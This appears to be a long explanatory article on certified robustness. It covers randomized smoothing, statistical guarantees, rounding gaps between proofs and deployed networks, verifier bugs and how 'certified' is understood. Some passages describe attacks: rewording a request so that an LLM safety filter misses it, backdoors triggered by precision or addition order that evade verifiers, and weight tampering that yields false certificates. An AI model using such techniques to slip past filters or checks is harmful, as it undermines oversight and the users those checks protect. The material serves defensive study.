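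These figures also depend on an unusually cautious voting rule. The smoothed filter labels a request unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies look unsafe, whereas the panda classifier needs a majority. With 10,000 copies and the 1% error rate in these tests, as few as four "unsafe" verdicts are enough to establish that the share exceeds the threshold. The low threshold allows much larger certificates. For changes to the picture alone, a vote split equally gives a radius of about 3.9 times the noise level, whereas it would give none under majority voting. The low threshold also makes the filter more likely to reject harmless requests.

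If the attacker can replace tokens instead of only appending them, the average certificate covers 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words in an unsafe request is often enough to change the filter's classification. Sometimes the new classification is correct, because the change has made the request harmless.

### Why a token limit misses a reworded request

Suppose the filter rejects "How do I open a locked door without the key?" An attacker can instead ask, "Describe ways of getting past a pin tumbler lock when nobody has what normally turns it." The purpose is the same, but almost every token is different. Erase-and-check cannot recover the first request by deleting words from the second, or from a translation into another language.

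Raising the limit does not solve the problem. A certificate that allowed the attacker to replace all ten tokens of a ten-token request would cover every rewording of that length, but also every harmless request of that length, so the filter would have to label all of these requests unsafe.

For the same reason, a developer can't define "harmful output" as anything within a small distance of a harmful answer. "Always mix these two cleaning products" and "Never mix these two cleaning products" differ by one word, yet only the first is dangerous advice. Two sets of instructions for the same dangerous act may have hardly any words in common. A small region around one harmful answer therefore contains harmless answers and leaves out most of the harmful ones. A filter's certificate guarantees only the label on the request, so it doesn't cover the language model's answer.

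Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify when two pictures have the same meaning. A developer could train a second model to detect this, but an attacker might fool both models at once, which would make a certificate based on the second model unsound. The researchers see this as a reason to keep using norms, which are at least precise.

### Is the small-change attacker worth defending against?

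Critics object that the ℓp threat model, in which a norm limits the attacker's change, describes few real attackers. Mangal and colleagues, who cite Gilmer and colleagues (2018) among those raising such concerns, summarise the critics' view that the threat model is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because real attackers need not keep their changes small, and too strong because it lets the attacker adjust every input value, which someone with a sticker cannot do. Apruzzese and colleagues make a related objection in the title of their paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. If a cruder method works, an attacker has no reason to calculate a tiny change to every pixel, so a certificate against that change protects against an attack nobody would use.

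The brightness result from TSS supports the first half of the objection. Brightening or darkening photographs was enough to make the undefended classifier fail on most of them. It is harder to establish what real attackers do, because the eyeglasses, T-shirts and altered signs were research demonstrations. Only records of actual attacks could show how often anyone uses small, calculated changes. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that developers deploy vulnerable models and rarely use certified defences. This fits the critics' view, but the heavy demands of certification could also explain it.

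In reply, Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. They argue that a model that changes its answer because of a difference nobody can see is relying on something irrelevant, and should not be trusted with larger changes either. Some attackers do control every pixel and have a reason to keep their changes small. For example, an advertiser might alter an advertisement so that an ad-blocker ignores it but readers see no difference. Mangal and colleagues also argue that defences against other attacks can build on methods developed for norms.

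TSS supports that last claim, since it certifies rotation by joining many small ℓ2 certificates. But a small-change certificate is not a necessary step towards every other kind. PatchCleanser certifies pictures against patches using ordinary classifiers, and its proof needs no ℓp guarantee. Requiring a small-change certificate as a minimum also demands little if the radius is small. The panda certificate, for example, does not even cover brightening the photograph by one level.

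Fitting the norm to a particular attacker is one way to answer both halves of the objection. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) does this for language models that look for attacks in network traffic. An attacker can choose the size of the packets they send, but not how the server responds. Li therefore adds noise only to the features that the attacker sets directly, 14 of them in one dataset. Covering a change of 0.05 to each of those 14 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.19, compared with 19 for the same change to every value in a large photograph. On two of three datasets, between 55% and 100% of the test cases were classified correctly and certified at the required radius.

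Li's results only weakly support the idea that guarding against impossible changes hurts performance. Adding noise to every feature made the system abstain on up to 68% of cases, but mostly because the model had been trained with noise only on the features the attacker controls. When the comparison model was trained with the same kind of noise used in testing, the targeted method's advantage fell to between 4 and 19 percentage points on that dataset. Adding noise to randomly chosen features gave results within 2 points of the targeted method's on average, although a certificate for those features would not cover the changes this attacker can make. The targeted certificate also leaves out features that the attacker can influence only indirectly, such as the average rate of traffic in both directions.

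## How much chance is there in a guarantee?

A developer might publish any of the following statements about an image classifier. They sound alike, but chance enters each one at a different point.

| Kind of statement | Example | Where chance comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No change of ℓ2 size up to 1.0 alters the answer for this photograph. | nowhere |
| Smoothing certificate | The same, with an error rate of 0.001. | the noise drawn for this photograph |
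| Marginal guarantee | The system wrongly approves at most 5% of photographs on average. | which photographs arrive, and which ones the developer used for calibration |
| Test score | The system certified and correctly classified 37% of 500 test photographs. | which photographs the tester picked |

Proofs and smoothing certificates are pointwise guarantees: they apply to each certified input separately. A marginal guarantee limits only the average error rate over many inputs. A test score measures performance on one set of photographs.

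### What the error rate of 0.001 means

The only source of chance in a smoothing certificate is the noise. An unlucky draw of 100,000 noisy copies can produce too many votes for "panda", so that the procedure overestimates the true share of "panda" votes and certifies too large a radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any input, the probability of a false certificate is at most α, the error rate the developer chose.

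If the certificate is true, no attack within the radius can change which class wins the vote. If it is false, at least one can, and an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. So α = 0.001 does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds.

α also does not limit the share of issued certificates that are false. Suppose a developer tries to certify a million photographs at radius 1.0, and none of them is robust at that radius. The procedure could still issue up to about 1,000 certificates, all of them false. If it issued 500,000 certificates for a more ordinary collection of the same size, up to about 1,000 of those, or 0.2%, could be false.

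The true number of false certificates is probably much lower. A certificate is false only if the estimate is too high and the classifier also changes its answer within the overstated radius. Real networks often keep their answer well beyond the certified radius, so a certificate based on an unlucky draw may still be true.

The quick vote that a running system uses to name a class can also be wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that it returns a class other than the true winner with probability at most α. Suppose someone alters the panda photograph within the certified radius, and the system classifies the altered copy by a quick vote. If α = 0.001 for both the certification and the vote, the chance that the system certifies the original and then gives the copy a class other than "panda" is at most 0.002, not counting abstentions.

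### Certifying many times

Small error rates add up over many attempts. In a million attempted certifications, the developer should expect at most about 1,000 false certificates.

Someone could also submit the same photograph repeatedly. If the system draws fresh noise each time, the chance of at least one false certificate in k attempts is at most

1 − 0.999ᵏ.

The chance of at least one false certificate is at most 9.5% in 100 attempts and 63% in 1,000. It reaches these limits only if every attempt has the full 0.001 probability of failing. A photograph that is robust at radius 1.0 can never receive a false certificate for that radius, however often someone submits it.

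Repetition matters most when someone can discard results they don't like, for example by keeping only the largest of 1,000 radii. The operator could store the first result for each photograph and return it every time, but a photograph with one slightly changed pixel would count as new.

A more reliable remedy is a smaller α. To keep the total risk over 1,000 attempts at 0.001, the developer can set α to 0.000001 for each attempt. This shrinks the radius only slightly. With 99,000 of 100,000 votes for "panda", the radius falls from about 1.15 to 1.14, and the largest possible radius falls from 1.91 to 1.82. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

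The limit applies if the attacker chooses a picture before the system draws the noise. An attacker who could predict the noise could search for a picture on which that draw gives a misleading result. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore assume in their own method that the system draws new noise for every query and that the attacker does not know it.

### A cheaper guarantee that holds on average

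Smoothing runs the network thousands of times on every input. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of these runs with a proxy certificate, a quick test that approves or rejects an answer with a limited error rate.

The system first chooses a class by a vote over 50 noisy copies. It then adds noise to the picture once more, runs the network once, and approves the answer if the network's score for that class is above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold in advance:

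1. Collect a few hundred clean, unlabelled pictures of the kind that the system will receive.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each one.
3. Set aside the pictures that receive a certificate. No attack within the radius can change the answer for them, so approving them is safe.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the quick test approves sufficiently few of the remaining pictures.

The smoothing proof lets the developer use clean pictures to set a limit that also holds under attack. An attacker can raise the chance that a noisy copy passes the test, but the proof limits the increase. For a radius of 0.14 and a noise level of 0.5, an average rate of 2.7% on clean pictures can rise to at most 5% under attack. The developer therefore calibrates to 2.7% to guarantee at most 5% under attack. With 500 calibration pictures, the test may approve at most 12 of the pictures that lack a full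 certificate.

The guarantee is that, on average, an attack changes the answer and the proxy still approves it for at most 5% of future inputs. (The full certificates used for calibration have a small error rate, which raises the limit to 5.1%.) The 5% is a share of all inputs, not of approved ones, so if the proxy approves half of the inputs, up to 10% of its approvals could be false.

The table compares the options on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.14. The last column gives the share of photographs that passed the proxy but failed full certification. Some of these may still be robust.

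| Method | Average runs per photograph | Photographs approved | Approved by the proxy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 2,000 | 70.06% | – |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| Proxy, then full smoothing if it rejects | 829 | 72.35% | 2.29% |

Used alone, the proxy reduces the computation for the whole process by a factor of about 39 and approves 14 percentage points fewer photographs. Zargarbashi and colleagues also report a 1,950-fold reduction, but that figure excludes the 50 runs needed to choose the class. The combined method approves 2.29 percentage points more photographs than full smoothing, but these extra photographs are ones that full smoothing did not approve.

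The proxy becomes less useful as the radius grows. At radius 0.5, 29% of the photographs pass, compared with 55% under full smoothing. At 0.75 the calibration fails, so none pass. More computation during calibration can help. For a vision transformer at radius 0.75, Zargarbashi and colleagues used 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration picture, and 39% of the photographs then passed the proxy.

### Who bears the errors

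Zargarbashi and colleagues state that theirs is not a guarantee about any particular input, class or subgroup. Their results on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12 show how much the error rate can vary between classes.

| Class | Approved | Approved without a full certificate | Share of approvals without a full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.75% | 12.0% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.16% | 12.4% |
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.51% | 3.8% |
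| Truck | 62.1% | 3.46% | 5.6% |
| All ten classes | 47.0% | 2.80% | 6.0% |

As a share of all pictures, cats and ships are approved without a full certificate at similar rates. But the proxy approves far fewer cats, so an approved cat is about three times as likely as an approved ship to lack a full certificate. The average would mislead someone who uses the system only for cats.

The errors also cluster among pictures that score just above the threshold. Those with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 had an error rate of 10% to 11%, compared with 0.1% for the highest-scoring tenth. An attacker who can choose which pictures to submit, as well as how to alter them, could concentrate on that range. The guarantee doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the clean pictures come from the same source as the calibration set. A pointwise guarantee would still hold, because it applies to whichever picture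 the attacker chooses.

A developer could set a separate threshold for each class, but this would need more calibration pictures.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer normally uses only one. In the CIFAR-10 test at radius 0.12, the target rate on clean pictures was 2.97%. Over 500 random calibration sets of 500 pictures each, the rate averaged 2.80% with a standard deviation of 0.76 points, so many individual sets gave a rate above the target. With 5,000 pictures in each set, the standard deviation fell to 0.34 points.

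Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. It is poorly suited to tasks where one wrong approval could cause serious harm.

### A statement about the whole model

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, offer a different kind of statistical guarantee. It describes how a model behaves on all the inputs it classifies with at least a given confidence, which they measure by the model's own score for its predicted class. In their stricter setting, the statement has this form:

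With at least 99% probability, fewer than 1% of the inputs that the model classifies with confidence κ or higher have a robust radius below ρ.

"Probably" in the title refers to the 99%, because the sample behind the statement might be unrepresentative. "Approximately" refers to the exceptions, here up to 1% of the confident inputs. The statement does not identify the exceptions, so it cannot certify a particular photograph.

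The method draws a large random sample of inputs, measures the radius of each, and looks for counterexamples, which are inputs with high confidence but a small radius. If one input in 10,000 were a counterexample, a sample of about 46,000 would have only a 1% chance of missing them all. Blohm and colleagues use 989,534 inputs so that the result holds for every combination of κ and ρ at once. If they find no counterexample, they conclude that fewer than 0.01% of all inputs are counterexamples. They consider only confidence levels that at least 1% of inputs reach, so fewer than 1% of the inputs that reach any such level are counterexamples (0.01% divided by 1%).

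The sample size does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels. Blohm and colleagues applied the method to a network with over nine million parameters. They also compared their guarantees with separate test data in 230 trials on 40 networks, and the two were consistent in 211 trials. They suggest that many of the other 19 mismatches arose because the sample did not match the test data. They had made the sample by adding noise to a smaller set of pictures, so it was not a random sample of new ones.

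The guarantee also depends on how each radius is measured. For networks that classify handwritten digits, Blohm and colleagues used bound propagation, which never overstates the radius. For the CIFAR-10 networks, and in further tests on the smaller digit networks, they ran an attack program and recorded the smallest successful change it found. A better attack might find a smaller one, so the statements based on this program put an upper limit only on how often this attack succeeds with a small change.

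### When the data change

Suppose a zoo uses the panda classifier on infrared pictures taken at night, although its developer tested it only on ordinary photographs. A proof for an infrared picture is still valid. A smoothing certificate is also still valid, with the same error rate of 0.001, because Cohen and colleagues' proof does not depend on where the input came from. But the system may certify fewer pictures, and more of its certified answers may be wrong.

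The test score may no longer predict how the system performs, because it is an average over a particular mixture of pictures. Suppose half of the test photographs show animals by day and half by night, with certified accuracies of 60% and 14%. The published score is then 37%. If nine out of ten of the zoo's pictures show animals at night, the zoo should expect about 19%, even if the system does as well on each type of picture as it did in the test. The score gives no reliable estimate for infrared pictures, which were not in the test.

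The marginal guarantee no longer applies either, because the threshold was calibrated on a different set of pictures. Zargarbashi and colleagues propose recalibrating with a few recent inputs and running the full certificate only on those, but the operator first has to notice that the data have changed.

For their global statement, Blohm and colleagues calculate how much a change in the data weakens the limit. They measure the change by Λ, the largest difference it makes to the probability of any event. The 1% limit then becomes

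(0.0001 + Λ) / (0.01 − Λ).

If Λ is 0.001, so that no probability changes by more than a tenth of a percentage point, the limit rises from 1% to about 12%. At a Λ of about 0.005, the limit reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. Λ is also hard to estimate for photographs.

The zoo can measure the certified ratio by running the verifier on an unlabeled sample of its own pictures. To measure certified accuracy, someone also has to label the sample.

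## Can a certified system fail because the proof does not match what runs?

A certified system can fail this way because a certificate describes one mathematical function, and the program that runs may compute a slightly different one. The certifier may also contain a mistake, or a developer may change the model or the surrounding software after certification.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

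Most proofs treat a network as a calculation with exact numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, so

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0.

Double precision, which uses 64 bits, gives the correct answer of 1. So does single precision if the computer does the subtraction first.

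The order matters because each neuron adds up many products, often hundreds or thousands, and the developer rarely controls the order in which they are added. That order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of pictures processed at once. When a computer runs many additions in parallel, the order may even differ from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same picture.

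In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can give, at its actual precision and in any order of additions that may occur. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic guarantees only theoretical soundness, unless the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

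For example, the sum of 512 ones, plus 2²⁴, minus 2²⁴, depends on the order of addition in single precision. Adding from left to right gives 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴ and then adds the ones, each 1 is lost to rounding, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. A verifier that tracks ranges from left to right gets exactly 512, because no step needs rounding, so its range excludes 0.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods can fail in this way under any fixed rounding rule. The intervals are reliable if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed network. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to find the order that gives the lowest possible result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is too hard to compute in general.

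### Backdoors that depend on the computer

Szász and colleagues then built networks that exploit this gap. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and inserted neurons that compute sums like the ones above. The results depend on the precision or the order of additions, and the attacker chooses which results activate a backdoor that changes the predictions. Because the way the computer calculates triggers the backdoor, the attacker does not have to alter the input.

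One of these networks classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 98.11% when it processed ten pictures at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one by one.

They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 test digits. Every configuration missed the backdoor that depended on precision. Of the three backdoors that depended on order, all ten configurations caught the easiest, six missed the second, and all ten missed the third, which uses the sum of 512 ones. The third did not activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, so it demonstrates a weakness in the proofs more than a working attack. They offer no practically sound verifier, and expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment.

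### Does rounding matter in an ordinary network?

Murray investigated whether rounding errors can make Lipschitz certificates false. A Lipschitz constant usually overstates a network's sensitivity, so the certificates might have enough margin to hold despite these errors. He tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues (2025) that is formally proven correct and calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

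The test covered three single-precision models, one each for MNIST (digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing pictures) and CIFAR-10. For each model, Murray moved from test images to the decision boundary and back to points just short of it. He found 30 false certificates per model, at radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The slack therefore does not make the certificates sound, but radii this small have no practical use, since the standard radii for these models are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. When the same models ran in half precision, a 16-bit format, false certificates appeared at radii up to about 0.009.

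He then searched at the standard radii, using only test images and altered images whose brightness levels were whole numbers. He found no certified test image with a differently classified image within the radius. The search could have missed one, but rounding errors in these models were very small and most images passed the check by a wide margin.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But near one million, single precision can store only multiples of 0.0625, so 0.90 becomes 0.875 when a computer adds a million and subtracts it again. More errors build up as the output layer multiplies and adds these large numbers, and the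 total rounding error grew about a millionfold.

| Altered model | ℓ2 radius | Certificates that Murray refuted | Share of certified test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 of 9,549 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

These counts are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases. An ordinary accuracy test would not expose the tampering, because the MNIST model's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two models' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

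### Leaving room for rounding

The usual Lipschitz check requires the margin to exceed the constant times the radius. A larger constant cannot account for rounding, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and subtracts two allowances:

margin − constant × radius − (rounding at the input + rounding anywhere within the radius) > 0.

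He needs both allowances because the proof compares two runs of the network, on the original picture and on a changed one, and each run has its own rounding errors. In the earlier Lipschitz example, panda's score was 0.86 higher than badger's and the constant was 1.0, so a radius of 0.8 leaves a margin of 0.06. The certifier can still issue the certificate if the allowances are 0.02 and 0.03, but not if they are 0.04 each, because together they exceed the margin.

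Murray computes the allowances layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. He also checks that no number can exceed the largest one the format can store. His limit on the error in each neuron's sum holds for any order of additions, so it closes one of the gaps that Szász and colleagues exploited. However, his computer-checked proof covers only one fixed order. The developer still has to know the precision, and the method does not cover chips with their own forms of arithmetic or software that merges several operations.

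The new certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the altered models at the standard radii. The table shows how much it lowers the certified ratio. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision, measured how far the single-precision results differed, and replaced part of the worst-case estimate with these measurements.

| Test set | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with measurements |
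|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the task, not the network's size, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same design and lost about one point. CIFAR-10 inputs are large compared with the certified radius, and larger numbers produce larger rounding errors. Murray's search found no false certificates for the unaltered CIFAR-10 model at this radius, so most of the lost certificates were probably true.

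Accounting for rounding error can lower certified accuracy even more with bound propagation. On the same CIFAR-10 network, an existing tool's certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray had set it up to undercount the rounding error. In half precision, neither his certifier nor this tool could certify anything, so developers who use 16-bit formats to save memory cannot yet rely on either method.

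### Rounding in randomized smoothing

Jia and Rinard first demonstrated false certificates from rounding in 2021, for complete verifiers. Voráček and Hein studied the problem in randomized smoothing in 2023. Smoothing is less vulnerable to rounding in one respect, because its proof holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds. But the proof assumes that the noise follows a perfect bell curve, while a computer draws the noise from a finite set of numbers and rounds again when adding it to the picture. In principle, someone could build a base classifier that uses the last digits of a noisy copy to work out which picture it came from. Two nearly identical pictures could then get very different votes, which the proof rules out. Ordinary training does not reward a network for learning to do this.

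The certifier's own rounding can also make the certified radius too large. Murray cites a 2024 study by Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, who found adversarial examples between the true radius and the inflated one.

### Faults in the verifier

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, which are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to most difficult verification problems. If a tool wrongly certifies an input, the error goes unnoticed until someone finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by training networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points within the radius, while resisting attacks almost everywhere else. It contains 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

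The 2025 verification competition included 50 problems of this type. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had proposed the benchmark, found a counterexample in all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of them as proven safe, and CORA did so for 18. The first scoring gave both tools points for these false proofs.

This happened because the organisers apply the 150-point penalty to a false proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, which they check by running the network themselves. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another because of rounding, so they scored the results twice, first strictly and then with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, NeuralSAT's points on this benchmark fell from 420 to −1,500, and CORA's from 180 to −2,700.

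The table covers the competition's main set of benchmarks. Wrong answers include false proofs and claimed counterexamples that the tool could not back up.

| Tool | Wrong answers, strict check | Wrong answers, with tolerance | Correct answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 2,425 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2,090 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1,854 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 1,596 |
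| NNV | 0 | 19 | 1,082 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,057 |

SobolBox's errors are expected, because it searches for violations by sampling and its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound. All 19 of NNV's errors came from one image benchmark, where the tolerance moved it from first place to last. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors. For every tool except SobolBox, fewer than 2% of the answers were wrong. The true number could be higher, because outside the few benchmarks with known answers, these counts include only false proofs that another tool exposed.

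Ladner and colleagues changed the rules again for the 2026 competition. The organisers now penalise a tool for a false proof only if another tool's counterexample works without any tolerance when they run it with fixed software versions. A counterexample that falls short by at most 0.0001 still earns points for the tool that found it. A tool can therefore still avoid the penalty for a false proof if all known counterexamples are borderline. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so the rule makes the verdicts repeatable but doesn't establish which are right.

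A formally verified certifier, such as the one by Tobler and colleagues, protects against programming errors in the certifier itself. But its guarantee assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, and it is slow because it computes with exact fractions. According to Murray, it took tens of hours to calculate the spectral norm of the CIFAR-10 model's first layer. His own certifier computes all the norms for that model in about 20 seconds, using double precision and tracking the rounding error. The theory behind it is formally proved, but its roughly 2,000 lines of Python are not. Developers can currently choose between a verified certifier that ignores the network's rounding and an unverified one that accounts for it.

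The verifier could also write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Kaulen and colleagues say that requiring such proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Preprocessing, compression and updates

A product usually alters a picture before the network receives it. For example, many classifiers subtract an average from each brightness value and divide by a typical spread, such as 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 makes every change four times as large. If the developer measured the panda certificate's radius of 1.0 after this step, the certificate covers a change of only 0.25 to the original picture. Cropping and resizing also affect how a change to the uploaded file reaches the network.

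Compressing a model after certification produces a different model, which the old certificate does not cover. Developers often store the weights with fewer bits, or remove some of them, so that the network can run on a phone. The certified radius may shrink only slightly. Suppose the original and compressed base classifiers disagree on at most 1% of the noisy copies of the panda photograph. The lower bound on panda's share then falls from 0.989 to 0.979, and the radius from 1.15 to about 1.02. The developer would have to establish the 1% by testing both networks on many noisy copies, so certifying the compressed model directly is simpler. Murray mentions methods that bound the difference between a network and its compressed version over a whole region, but they assume that both run in exact arithmetic.

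An update to the weights requires new certificates for the same reason. A new software library or graphics card may change the rounding even if the weights stay the same.

### When the certificate covers only one component

The proof may also cover only a small part of the product. One benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues uses sentences someone might send to a chatbot, including medical questions. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, over a box of values that contains several known rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not apply to any rewording that the language model places outside the box.

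In other cases, researchers simplify the system to make a proof possible. For an object-detection benchmark, they replaced the main part of a standard detector with a much smaller network. For a database benchmark, they trained one large network to replace a system in which the first network chooses which network runs next. These substitutions are reasonable for testing verifiers, but the proofs do not apply to the original systems.

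Even a certificate for the complete classifier may not cover the decision the product makes. Suppose a zoo's gate opens only if the panda score is above 0.8. An attacker could lower the score from 0.9 to 0.7 without exceeding the certified radius. The predicted class would still be "panda", as guaranteed, but the gate would stay shut.

### Honest mistakes and tampering

Rounding is a minor risk for a supplier who trained the model honestly and runs it in single or double precision. Murray's false certificates for unaltered models occurred only at tiny radii, and a supplier can add some margin by stating a slightly smaller radius than the one computed. An error in preprocessing, an outdated certificate or a bug in the verifier is a greater concern, because each can make the guarantee wrong by a large amount even without an attacker.

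The supplier can look for these mistakes by attacking the complete product with changes smaller than the certified radius. If an attack succeeds, the proof doesn't match what runs, unless the success is one of the rare errors that smoothing allows. A failed attack doesn't prove that everything matches. To catch outdated certificates, the supplier can record a digital fingerprint of the model file and preprocessing code with each certificate and check it whenever the product starts.

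Rounding is a serious concern when a company certifies a model whose weights came from someone it does not trust. An accuracy test on the deployed system would expose the backdoors that Szász and colleagues activated, if it used the same hardware, precision and batch size as the product, but it would not expose Murray's altered models. Inspecting the weights might reveal values of a million, but a more careful attacker might hide the change better. A certifier that accounts for rounding offers stronger protection, since Murray's rejected all of his altered models at the standard radii. It should also reject networks with the very large weights that Szász and colleagues used, but he did not test any.

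## What do non-specialists take "certified" to mean?

In ordinary use, "certified" means that an authority has checked and approved something. A certified electrician, for example, has passed an examination. In robustness research, the word means that someone has proved a statement, or established it with a small chance of error, under stated assumptions. A developer can run a certifier and obtain a valid certificate for a model that no regulator or auditor has seen.

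Both senses appear in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which reports interviews with people who build machine-learning systems. The paper uses "certified defenses" for methods with formal guarantees, but one participant uses "certifications" for training courses on security and privacy, which he says help convince big clients. A company could truthfully call itself certified in either sense.

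Suppose a zoo is thinking of buying the panda classifier, and the supplier's brochure says "certified robust against attacks, error rate 0.001". The zoo's manager might wrongly conclude that the classifier is always right, that it is safe from every attack, that an official body has approved it, or that it is 99.9% safe.

### The false-security argument

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, meaning a show of protection that makes people feel safer than they are. The guarantee covers only certain kinds of attack, up to a certain size, but the name "certified defence" suggests an absolute improvement, and researchers describe the guarantee as holding however the attacker behaves. A company that trusts it too much may see no need for other security measures, and an attacker can then exploit whatever the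 certificate doesn't cover. Developers may also become complacent about improving the model. Cullen and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that researchers were underestimating how this wording affects non-expert users.

A supplier could advertise a certified classifier without stating the radius, since a certificate of radius 0.01 is as valid as one of radius 1.0. Something similar has happened with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that uses random noise to limit what released data can reveal about any one person. A number called ε (epsilon) describes how strong the protection is. A large ε means weak protection, but a company can still truthfully say that it uses differential privacy. *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022) recounts that Apple at first did not publish its ε, and that researchers worked it out from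 the software and found the protection much weaker than academics usually consider reasonable.

Cullen and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that any improvement in security is worth having, even an incomplete one. They accept this, but think it highly likely that certificates presented as guarantees will produce security theatre instead. The second is that researchers can leave wider communication until later, because certificates are still meant for technical users. They reply that technical users also need to understand the limits, and that without clear explanations, non-technical people may overestimate what a certificate covers.

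Their reply to the first objection is a prediction that they don't support with measurements. It depends on readers thinking the guarantee covers more than it does and then dropping other protections. A manager who overrates the certificate but keeps every other safeguard loses little. The danger is also mostly in the future, because developers rarely use certified defences today. Of the 21 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed, 20 had not implemented any defence against attacks on machine learning.

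### Evidence from other guarantees

A limited search found no study that asked lay readers what they think a robustness certificate guarantees, though one may exist. Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations.

*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), the closest study in subject, asked engineers at Bosch how difficult they find formal notation and whether using formal methods increases their confidence that a system is safe. But these engineers have technical training that the zoo manager lacks. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends, as a requirement for audits, that non-technical users receive clear summaries, but this does not test what people understand.

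The remaining evidence is less direct. It comes from research on privacy guarantees, labels and probabilities, and from interviews about attacks on machine learning.

### "Safe from every attack"

Differential privacy is a useful comparison because its guarantee is also precise but limited. In its central form, a company collects people's real data and adds noise only to the results it publishes, so a hacker who breaks into the database can read the real data. In the local form, each person's device adds noise before sending the data, so the company never holds the real data.

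Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, studied what people expect from differential privacy. They collected 76 published descriptions and condensed them into six short ones, none of which mentioned whether the system was central or local. They then surveyed 1,208 online workers in the United States, asking them to imagine that a salary-transparency project or a medical research charity had requested their data. Six groups each read one description, and a seventh read nothing about privacy protection. Everyone then judged whether their information could leak in various ways.

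The table shows where a description clearly increased people's expectations of protection. Each figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of expecting protection among people who read the description divided by the odds among people who read none. For example, if 25 out of 100 people expected protection without a description, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that 40 out of 100 expected it with one.

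| What the description emphasised | Hackers | Police with a court order | Data analysts | Published charts | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is the "gold standard" | 1.94 | – | – | 1.64 | – |
| It adds statistical noise | 1.96 | – | 2.40 | 2.15 | 2.22 |
| It allows analysis without compromising privacy | – | – | 2.06 | 1.76 | – |
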